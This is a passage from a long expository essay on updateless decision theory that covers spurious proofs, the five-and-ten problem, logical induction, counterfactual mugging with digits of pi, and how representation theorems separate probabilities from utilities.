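Slepnev's method also requires the outcome to depend only on what the agent returns. No agent could do well in every world if it could be punished in some of them for its source code or for thinking too long.

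Games between different agents are a more serious problem because they are so common. The prisoner's dilemma is easy if the two players have identical programs and identical payoffs, but Slepnev thought that making the payoffs slightly unequal "breaks everything". To prove the payoff from cooperating, an agent has to prove what the other player will do. The other player acts on the highest payoff it can prove, so the agent must prove that the other player won't find a proof of a higher one. That again requires proving that the proof system is consistent.

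### Is it enough for the intuition to be right?

Most problems are too hard for an agent to prove everything, so a general test for a good intuition would help. One idea is to penalize an intuition for giving high probability to false statements. A commenter on Slepnev's post had once thought this might work, but then gave a counterexample. The world program returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The intuition gives 99 per cent probability to "returning 1 implies 1" and to "returning 2 implies 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5.

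Both of the intuition's statements are now true. The one about returning 2 describes what happened, and the one about returning 1 has a false premise. But the agent got 995 less than it could have because it relied on them. Another participant remarked that a mathematical intuition could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

The two-copy game, in which copies 1 and 2 must give different answers, has the same problem. The participant who tried to save UDT1 by deriving its intuition from general conditions worked through this game one value of M at a time. There are two possible inputs, two outputs and four histories (AA, AB, BA and BB, with copy 1's answer first), so M has 16 values to fill in.

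Half of the values are zero from the start because, for example, the history can't be BA or BB if copy 1 returns A. The other eight form four pairs, each of which must add up to one. The first condition, certainty, leaves two ways to fill in each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible intuitions.

The second condition is accuracy, meaning that the agent gets the payoff it expects. If ties go to A, five of the 16 intuitions are accurate for both copies, and four of these win the $20. The fifth reproduces UDT1's original failure. Each copy is certain that the other will match it, so both expect to get nothing, and both return A and get nothing.

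Certainty and accuracy therefore don't guarantee a win. The losing intuition fails only the last condition, counterfactual accuracy, because if copy 1 alone had switched to B, both copies would have won. Two intuitions pass:

| Supposition | What one intuition predicts | What the other predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 returns A | AB | AA |
| Copy 1 returns B | BB | BA |
| Copy 2 returns A | AA | BA |
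| Copy 2 returns B | AB | BB |
| What the copies actually do | AB, for $20 | BA, for $20 |

The condition also excludes two intuitions with which the copies win. Under each, one copy wrongly believes that the other would switch whenever it did, so it expects $20 from either answer.

This is a real derivation, since the intuition wasn't given the winning answers. But counterfactual accuracy assumes much of what the intuition was supposed to provide, because it requires a fact about what would have followed from an answer that nobody gave. In this game, you can find that fact by changing one copy's answer and leaving the other's alone. If you do the same in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy with the same input, defecting always looks better, which is the mistake UDT is meant to avoid. The participant suspected that other problems would need a much subtler condition.

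### The five-and-ten problem

Relying on proof instead of truth excludes the misleading intuition in the commenter's example, but it can fail in another way. If an agent can prove what it will do, it can prove anything about the actions it won't take. Slepnev's 2010 agent has some protection because it keeps searching up to the length limit and acts on the highest payoff it has found. An agent that stops as soon as it has found one payoff for each action can choose the wrong action.

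Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives a simple example. The agent can take five, which pays 5, or ten, which pays 10. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and takes the action with the higher payoff. It ought to take ten. The argument that it takes five uses Löb's theorem, according to which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. It runs as follows:

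1. Peano arithmetic proves that taking five pays 5, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose Peano arithmetic also proves that the agent takes five.
3. Then it proves that the agent doesn't take ten.
4. The statement "if the agent takes ten, it gets 0" now has a premise that Peano arithmetic can refute, so this statement is provable too.
5. The agent finds this proof before it finds any other payoff for ten.
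6. It compares 5 with 0 and takes five.
7. So if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes five, the agent takes five. Peano arithmetic can itself prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes five.
8. Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so the agent really does take five.

The agent makes no logical mistake. It believes that ten pays 0, and it never finds out otherwise because it never takes ten. But the argument doesn't apply to every agent. For steps 1 and 5, Peano arithmetic has to prove which proofs the agent will find, which requires a lot of information about the order of its search. If those steps always worked, the same argument would show that the agent takes ten, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

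Slepnev constructed a related failure in March 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. A separate program supplies a proof, and the agent acts on it after checking that it is valid. Action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. The program searches for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and that any other action pays at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1. Both claims are then true, the second vacuously, because the agent takes no other action. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The program finds the proof, and the agent gets 5.

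Slepnev concluded that UDT can't use just any mathematical intuition that always returns valid arguments, because a valid argument can lead the agent to a bad action. He also showed how a designer might build a bad one by accident. Suppose the program has to do a very long calculation before it pays out the 10. An honest proof has to follow that calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it and may be much shorter. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious proof first. (If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0, the spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.)

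### Playing chicken with the universe

In Nesov's repair, the agent checks whether its proof system proves that it won't take some action before it compares payoffs. If so, it takes that action immediately, which people on the forum call "playing chicken with the universe". Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so a system that proves only true statements can't contain such a proof. The agent therefore can't derive a payoff for an action by first proving that it won't take it.

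Slepnev used the rule in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. To find out whether a statement has a proof, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches for one and stops when it succeeds. The agent then goes through three steps:

1. If its proof system proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action.
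2. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for every action, and gives up if some action has none.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world program alone that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both boxes pays $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking only the closed box pays $42. The two payoffs for that action contradict each other, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't take only the closed box. By step 1, the agent would then take only the closed box, and the system would have proved something false. The system therefore can't prove any other payoffs, and the agent takes only the closed box.

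The oracle removes the limit on proof length in Slepnev's earlier agent, which was arbitrary because nothing in the world program determines it. But no computer can do what a halting oracle does. The result also requires the proof system to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Slepnev first wrote that a wrong payoff would make the system inconsistent, but changed this after a reader pointed out that a consistent system can prove something false about the agent. Every action must also have a provable payoff, which is often not the case in games between players with different interests.

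Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent could do without the rule if it had the oracle and knew its own search order. This agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action, goes down the list in order, and keeps the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen shows that it always keeps either the true payoff or the one at the top of the list. In the five-and-ten problem, the theorem gives these results when ties go to ten:

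| Top of the list for five | Top of the list for ten | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Five |
| 0 | 0 | Ten |
| 10 | 10 | Ten |

With zero at the top of both lists, the agent gets the right answer only because of the tie-breaking rule. A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs can guarantee the best result only by putting the highest possible payoff at the top of every list. A proof that the agent won't take an action would then make that action look as good as possible, which has much the same effect as Nesov's rule, so playing chicken is the only safe strategy for agents of this type.

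Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

Alternatively, we could let the agent prove such things and teach it to recognise spurious payoffs. One of Slepnev's readers suggested treating a payoff as spurious if its shortest proof relies on proving that the agent won't take the action. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer.

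*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a similar conjecture of Garrabrant's. In its example, action 2 has a payoff of 5, while action 1 has a payoff of 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 10. Such a proof would let Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So the agent takes action 2. Peano arithmetic can formalize enough of this reasoning to prove that if the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

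Yet almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that action 1 would really have paid 10. Checking for proofs about the agent's choice wouldn't catch this error, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that this agent avoids action 1. This case is harder than the five-and-ten problem because the misleading payoff comes from what taking the action would imply about arithmetic.

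The difficulty remains when probabilities replace proofs. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a deterministic agent assigns probability zero to every action the agent won't take. The usual definition of conditional probability divides by that zero, so the agent can't use it to work out what would follow from those actions.

Making the agent slightly random removes the zero probability but can introduce new errors. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. When it considers taking the best action, it has to assume that its hardware is damaged and that it should pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action may look worse than the bad one.

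The obvious probabilistic version of playing chicken is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may raise the probability of the unwanted actions only from zero to an infinitesimal. Benson-Tilsen sees this as a reason to study agents that don't automatically know everything that follows from their beliefs.

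## What supplies probabilities when proof runs out?

An agent that doesn't know everything that follows from its beliefs can't always wait for a proof before choosing. In the mugging, it may be able to read all of Omega_Predict but not have time to run it. It then needs to use what it has worked out so far to assign values to *a*, the chance of a favourable forecast if it pays, and *b*, the chance if it refuses.

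Ordinary probability theory can't supply probabilities for mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because any statement implies a true one. Probability theory requires B to be at least as likely as A whenever A implies B, so a reasoner who follows this law must be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Later writers proposed that a reasoner should apply the law only to implications it has already proved, but this doesn't determine which probabilities it should assign before it finds the proofs.

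### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 1/2. Their method, logical induction, works as follows:

1. A deductive process publishes theorems day by day. By day n it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
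2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence and has to buy and sell at those prices.
3. Traders look at the prices, past and present, and place orders. Each trader is a program whose computing time on day n may grow only as fast as some fixed power of n.

On a given day, a trader's shares have a value for each way of assigning true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

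For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the deductive process had published the theorem, the trader would gain 50 cents every day from then on, and it would have risked only what it spent before then.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B can be proved. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 in total. At least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

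Some sentences are about the market itself, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that at some price the trader neither buys nor sells.

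The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders and admits one more each day. It limits each trader's losses and combines the admitted traders into one, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so these prices prevent every trader on the list from exploiting it.

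This guarantees that the price of every sentence settles down, because a trader could otherwise keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high. It also guarantees that if an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In the mugging, suppose we can prove for each input that Omega_Predict agrees with S. A logical inductor would eventually assign high probability to agreement on new inputs before it could run either program on them.

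### Why isn't this a mathematical intuition?

A UDT agent has to choose on a particular day, but logical induction's guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so the criterion allows any prices on the day the agent must choose. The agent also can't calculate how long to wait for reliable prices. If it had a general rule for when the price of a provable sentence will be close to $1, it could use that rule to determine which sentences have proofs, and no program can do that for every sentence.

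Someone also has to choose an order for the traders, and the early prices depend on that order. Like the choice of universal machine for the universal prior, this choice matters less and less over time but may matter a great deal early on. The agent also can't make the algorithm focus on the sentence its decision depends on.

More time wouldn't remove the difficulty with outputs the agent doesn't return. Suppose S refuses to pay, and the price of "S pays" has dropped to a tenth of a cent. The obvious way to get *a* from the market is

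a = price of "S pays and Omega_Predict forecasts payment" / price of "S pays"

The top price can be anything from zero to a tenth of a cent, so *a* can be anything from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0, refusing looks right and S keeps refusing. Even a trader with a proof that the forecast always matches S can earn at most a tenth of a cent a share by correcting the price. If the price of "S pays" falls fast enough, the trader's total profit stays limited and the market still meets the criterion. The result resembles the five-and-ten problem, where the agent never finds out that it was wrong about the other action.

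Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the old theorems plus that sentence. But if S refuses, the deductive process will eventually refute "S pays". After that, no assignment of true or false to sentences is consistent with the enlarged set of theorems, so a trader's shares have no defined value. No trader can then exploit the market, whatever its prices, so being a logical inductor no longer constrains those prices.

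How to reason about what would follow if a proven theorem were false is an open problem. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have talked about non-modular elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, we can derive a contradiction from the assumption that it is false, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that 1 equals 2. A good reasoner should still be able to give the kind of answer the mathematician gave in 1993.

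Some questions about world-programs may never be settled. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers claims such as "this infinite checkerboard contains an infinite black column". Betting on a version of this claim that checks only the first t rows and columns can mislead, however large t becomes. If column x is black up to height x and white above it, every check finds a column that is black in every row checked, although no column is black for ever. The paper proposes a different market, but it lacks the usual property that traders gain by pushing prices towards their own probabilities. Such questions matter for UDT because a utility function over complete execution histories may depend on whether some program runs for ever.

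### Conditioning or surgery?

An agent can work out what follows from an output by conditioning. It starts with a distribution in which its own output is uncertain, supposes that it returns the output in question, and reads off the probability of everything else. LessWrong's entry on UDT quotes Nate Soares's recollection that Dai is holding out for an approach based on "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution", and that Dai doesn't endorse the use of causal graphs in functional decision theory.

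In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent imagine that its decision function returns a different output. This resembles intervening on a causal graph, where you cut the links between an action and its causes, set the action and work out the effects. Here the agent sets the function's output instead of the action, so the output of every accurate model of the function changes too, just as calculators on Mars and Venus would both show a different result if 123 × 456 had a different answer.

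The two methods agree about Newcomb's problem but can disagree about the smoking lesion. In that story, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer, while people without it have a 1 per cent risk. Smoking has no effect on the cancer. It is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, and Newcomb's predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected values are:

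| Option | By conditioning | By surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take only the closed box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Newcomb: take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Lesion: don't smoke | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × (1 − p) |
| Lesion: smoke | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 |

Here p is the agent's overall risk of cancer. Surgery on the agent's decision doesn't change p, because the lesion doesn't model that decision. An agent that conditions on its decision instead treats the lesion like the predictor, and so gives up a harmless pleasure.

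UDT avoids some of the trouble with conditioning because it doesn't condition on what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that invests in a company and gives a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher writes to ask for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An agent that conditions on having received the letter reasons that paying means there is no scandal, so it pays $100 million to avoid bad news worth $150 million. But consider the two policies before any letter arrives:

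expected loss from paying = 0.996 × $100m + 0.004 × $150m = $100.2m

expected loss from refusing = 0.004 × $150m = $0.6m

An agent that conditions on its policy refuses to pay, as long as the policy itself is no evidence of a scandal. Conditioning on the policy doesn't help the agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware, because that agent's output is itself evidence of damage.

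Surgery avoids dividing by a probability close to zero, but whoever draws the graph has to specify how far the change spreads. Suppose 123 × 456 were 56,089 instead of 56,088. Both calculators would show 56,089, but it is much less clear what a third calculator would show for 456 × 123, or for 123 × 457. In the mugging, Omega may predict S using a shortcut that looks nothing like S's code. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether the shortcut counts as a model of S, and *a* and *b* depend on that decision.

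With conditioning, the distribution is supposed to contain these connections already. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason to hope that it can. It proves that under a version of the universal prior over whole universes, an agent's policy and its environment are never even roughly independent. The weight on a combination of the two can differ from the product of their separate weights by more than any fixed factor. This makes sense because a program that has already described the agent can reuse that description for a copy of the agent inside a predictor. But no computer can calculate that prior, so a bounded agent would still need an approximation.

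### The mugging with a digit of pi

So far, the trouble has been with *a* and *b*. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of the coin, the mathematical intuition also has to supply the probability of losing the toss.

Suppose Omega looks at a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, it asks for $100. If it is even, it pays $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on odd. As in Dai's program, the agent starts with $100. The designer writes a single world-program that calculates the digit, so she has no weights to choose. Let q be the logical probability that the digit is odd, and assume for now that the agent is certain Omega predicts correctly. Then

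expected utility of paying = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 10,100

expected utility of refusing = 100

| What the agent has worked out | q | Paying | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 0.5 | 5,050 | 100 | Pay |
| Some signs that it is odd | 0.95 | 505 | 100 | Pay |
| Strong signs that it is odd | 0.995 | 50.5 | 100 | Refuse |
| The digit itself, which is odd | 1 | 0 | 100 | Refuse |

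Calculating the digit moves the agent down the table, but hearing Omega say that it is odd does not, because UDT1.1 ignores its input when it compares policies. UDT was supposed to stop an agent from abandoning a good plan after seeing tails, but here the agent abandons the plan because it has finished a calculation. At q = 0.5, the agent can foresee this. If it will refuse to pay after calculating an odd digit, Omega will predict the refusal, and the agent can expect $100 instead of $5,050. It would therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid ever calculating the digit.

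The natural repair is to treat theorems as UDT treats observations. The agent keeps the probabilities from some earlier stage of its thinking and uses them to choose a policy that covers both an odd digit and an even one. It uses later calculations only to determine which part of the policy to carry out. This agent is logically updateless, and it pays even after it has worked out the digit.

But someone has to choose the stage of reasoning that supplies the probabilities. For a coin, we can use the moment before the toss, but there was never a time when pi's digits were undecided. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 because the first digit of pi, 3, is odd, and says it would have rewarded you if the digit had been even. You can correctly calculate that you should pay if you start from a state in which you know nothing about pi, or that you should keep your money if you start from what you learned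 at school.

Going back as far as possible isn't safe, because an agent that knows no mathematics doesn't know that Omega's prediction matches its own answer. If the agent isn't certain of the prediction, and its beliefs about the digit and about the prediction are independent, it should pay when

a − b > 0.01 × q / (1 − q)

This condition is the same as the one for the coin, with *q* in place of the designer's weight *w*. At an early stage, *a* and *b* may be equal, so the agent refuses. At a late stage, *q* is 1 and no margin is large enough. The agent has to judge from a stage when it understands the predictor but doesn't yet know the digit. If the predictor is harder to work out than the digit, there may be no such stage.

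Logical induction doesn't pick one out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short account by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), counts it as a strength that logical inductors trust their own reasoning process. In the longer paper, this includes trusting their future beliefs more than their current ones. That is sensible for someone who wants to know whether the digit is odd. A logically updateless agent also accepts that its later beliefs are more accurate, but it has to choose using its earlier ones.

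*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty and suggests using it in games between programs that can read each other's code. The probability assigned to "my opponent cooperates" can then change while both programs are still looking for proofs. An agent that updates on theorems needs probabilities that change in this way. A logically updateless agent has to decide which day's probabilities to keep. Whoever makes that decision also determines whether the agent pays, which matters to the dispute over whether the distribution is part of the problem or of the solution.

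### Should the agent take an average at all?

All these sums average over logical probabilities. *Towards a New Decision Theory* used such averages only as a placeholder. In March 2026, Dai commented that the question was still open, partly in reply to Garrabrant, who had found it weird that anyone would formalise UDT with expected utility.

The Allais paradox, which *On The Independence Axiom* discusses at length, shows what averaging rules out. The original uses ordinary chances, but the same payoffs can depend on two distant digits of pi, read as a number from 00 to 99:

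| Number | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 to 88 | €1m | €1m | €0 | €0 |
| 89 to 98 | €1m | €5m | €1m | €5m |
| 99 | €1m | €0 | €1m | €0 |

Offered ordinary gambles with these odds, most people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C. No agent that averages can have both preferences. If u is its utility for money, preferring A to B requires

0.11 × u(€1m) > 0.10 × u(€5m) + 0.01 × u(€0)

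and preferring D to C requires the opposite. The top row can't make a difference, because A and B pay the same there, and so do C and D.

One can answer by describing the outcomes more fully, as with the parent who tosses a coin for the car. A reader of the post suggested that choosing A can make sense for people who would be especially disappointed to miss a near-certain million. A UDT agent's utility function can depend on disappointment, which is an event in a history, but not on the logical probabilities themselves. Dai's rule therefore can't represent a dislike of the 1 per cent risk itself, whether or not anyone feels disappointed.

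The post's strongest argument for the independence axiom, and so for averaging, comes from a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. He showed that independence follows if you carry out your plans and, at each point, choose based only on what is still possible. Someone who chooses this way but violates independence may plan to take B, because it goes well with what would happen on tails, and then want A once the coin has landed heads. A trader can charge her for switching to B before the toss and again for switching back to A afterwards.

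Neither kind of UDT agent meets both of Hammond's conditions in the mugging with pi. The logically updateless agent carries out its plan for the sake of an even digit that it knows is impossible. The agent that updates on theorems considers only what is still possible, but it abandons its plan. Hammond's result therefore can't show that either agent has to average, though it doesn't rule out averaging. The logically updateless agent in the table decides to pay by taking an ordinary average.

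Benja Fallenstein gave a different defence in 2012, which the post also discusses. She imagined an AI that compares complete plans for every situation and picks one, much as UDT1.1 does. If one result of an experiment would make a plan look better and the other would make it look no worse, the AI should already think better of the plan. This is a good reason for such an agent to average over the outcomes of a coin flip. But Fallenstein's AI is a perfect Bayesian, so it already knows every digit of pi, and her argument doesn't show how an agent that hasn't worked them out should choose.

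## Can an agent's choices separate its probabilities from its utilities?

If theory can't say where an agent's probabilities come from, we might try to infer them from its behaviour. Decision theorists' standard tool for this is a representation theorem. Under such a theorem, if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One typical condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

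The best-known theorem of this kind is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. In his theory, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and only one probability function fits the agent's preferences. But Karni points out in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) that this uniqueness depends on the convention that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. Savage's conditions don't imply this convention, and no choice between his options could refute it.

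Suppose there are two states, and a bet pays x dollars in the first and y dollars in the second. Here are three agents who might take it:

| Agent | Probabilities of the two states | Utility of a dollar in each state | Expected utility of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 and 4 | 5x + 2y |
| Second | 0.2 and 0.8 | 25 and 2.5 | 5x + 2y |
| Third | 5/7 and 2/7 | 7 and 7 | 5x + 2y |

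They rank all such bets the same way. Savage's convention picks out the third description because it is the only one in which a dollar is worth the same in both states. But the agent's actual probabilities and utilities might be those in the first or second description.

Karni's proof extends this to any number of states. It uses any function γ that gives each state a positive number, within some fixed limit. Each state's probability is multiplied by its γ, and the utilities in that state are divided by the same γ. All the probabilities are then divided by their sum so that they add up to one. The γ cancels out of every product, so every option's expected utility changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Setting γ to 0.4 in the first state and 1.6 in the second turns the first agent into the second. Infinitely many priors therefore fit the same choices. With only two states,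 any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes.

### The wife's bet

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case, she bets like someone who values money the same either way and puts his chance of recovery at about 18 per cent. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

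Some theorists think there is no problem to solve, since all the descriptions predict the same choices. In *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), Tsakas writes that early decision theorists wanted to predict choices and to show that subjective probability could be well defined, not to find out what people actually believe. He replies that an investor who consults a property expert about house prices wants to know what the expert believes, not whether the expert will buy a house.

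His own solution uses an extra event that the wife has no stake in. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial, and the doctors tell her there is a 50 per cent chance that he gets a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took, so her bets on the pill, given his health, reveal her real probabilities. Say they show a 20 per cent chance of the placebo if he recovers and 60 per cent if he doesn't. For these to average out at 50 per cent, she must think a man in the trial has a 25 per cent chance of recovering. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is then

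0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 10 per cent

which was her belief before anyone mentioned a trial.

This works, but it relies on the doctors' 50 per cent, a probability that doesn't come from her bets. Other methods also need more than ordinary choices. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021), for example, uses the agent's hypothetical preferences on the supposition that some event has happened.

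### Expected utility as a ratio

Savage's theory requires people to rank strange gambles, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that avoids them, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In this theory, the options are propositions, such as "I go to the coast". A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

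In 2009 Nesov wrote this kind of expected utility as a ratio. P(A) is the probability of A. Q(A) is what you get by multiplying the probability of each way A could be true by its utility and adding up the results. Then

expected utility of A = Q(A) / P(A)

If all the utilities are positive and we scale them so that Q sums to one over all possibilities, Q follows the same rules as a probability, and we can update it on evidence in the same way. So we can replace a probability and a utility with two probability functions, and blend one into the other.

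For example, an agent might go to the coast or the hills, in rain or sun. The new probability P′ in this table is the average of P and Q:

| Possibility | P | Utility, Q/P | Q | P′ | New utility, Q/P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, rain | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.57 |
| Coast, sun | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 1.09 |
| Hills, rain | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.89 |
| Hills, sun | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 1.23 |
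| **Coast** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| **Hills** | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

The hills come out ahead under both descriptions, and every other comparison between sets of these possibilities also gives the same result. The new description is of a more optimistic agent, who thinks good outcomes are more likely but gains less utility from each improvement.

The exact limits on this blending come from Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, states the theorem, two descriptions give the same preferences if and only if their utilities are related by

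U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d), with ad − bc > 0

and P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d), where cU + d is positive for every proposition and equals one for the proposition that is always true. In the table, a is 1, b is 0, and c and d are both 1/2. There is one exception to the freedom. If utility has no upper or lower limit, cU + d would turn negative somewhere unless c were zero, so the probabilities can't change. Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation of why Savage's theory ties probabilities down more tightly, which is that it uses a richer set of preferences, including preferences between gambles that could never take place.

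Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, show how much the extra preferences matter. Eve has sent a paper to a journal, which will accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. We know which news she would rather hear, for instance that Alice is handling the paper rather than Bob. These preferences are consistent with a range of probabilities for the three results, from less to more optimistic. But if we also know her preferences about news for a large family of other acts, and they fit together in the right way, only one probability and utility are consistent with them all.

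### Why divide preferences into beliefs and values?

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai took up Nesov's result and asked two questions. The first was why human preferences have a structure that lets them be divided into beliefs and values, which again depends on whether they split between worlds. The second was why we use this particular division when so many others describe the same preferences.

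Dai thought this mattered because we treat beliefs as more objective than values. His example was Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal in which an AI works out what an ideal humanity would want. The AI corrects people's wrong beliefs but treats their values with much more respect. One reader objected that how we separate beliefs from values isn't very interesting, because it doesn't change behaviour. Dai replied that it does matter to Yudkowsky's proposal, and that if it shouldn't, this seemed to be an argument against the proposal.

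The first two agents in the table of bets show why Dai is right about this. Offer them either $1 in the first state or $2 in the second. Both take the $1, because 5 is more than 4. Now suppose the first state really has a probability of 0.3, and somebody corrects both agents' beliefs while leaving their values alone:

| | $1 in the first state | $2 in the second state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
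| First agent, corrected | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × 4 × 2 = 5.6 | $2 in the second state |
| Second agent, corrected | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 | 0.7 × 2.5 × 2 = 3.5 | $1 in the first state |

They behaved identically until someone tried to help them.

A comment under the post tentatively offers two reasons for the usual division between probabilities and utilities. An agent with a probability function and a utility function has to update only the probability function, while an agent with two probability functions has to update both. It also helps people to share a prior and differ mostly in their utilities, because someone you trust can then tell you a conclusion without going through all the evidence. These reasons explain why the division is useful, but they don't show that an agent's preferences can be divided in only one way.

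Another commenter suggested distinguishing beliefs from values by whether evidence changes them, since most animals' basic values stay fixed for life while their beliefs vary. A critic objected with the example of a dog that barks and is poked with a hot poker. The dog will bark less, but it could have learned that barking leads to pain, or it could now value barking less. The change in its brain may just be a weaker connection to whatever makes it bark. The commenter's test would class UDT's world weights as values, since they never change with evidence. That fits the caring view, but someone who thinks the weights measure reality can reply that they stay fixed only because UDT is defined not to update them.

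### When the options are programs

Savage's theory starts from a list of states and a list of outcomes, and UDT has neither in quite his sense. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) instead starts from options that are short programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". A UDT1.1 policy has the same form, with inputs in place of the broker's advice.

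Blume and colleagues call their main condition cancellation. Suppose an agent likes "do a" at least as much as "if t, do a; otherwise do b". These programs differ only when t is false, when the first does a and the second does b. The agent must then like "if t, do b; otherwise do a" at least as much as "do b", because these programs also differ only when t is false, and in the same way. Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent can compare all its options and meets the general version of this condition, we can construct states, outcomes, one probability function and one utility function that reproduce its preferences.

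The construction is far from unique. In one of their examples, an agent ranks four programs, from best to worst:

1. do a
2. if t, do a; otherwise do b
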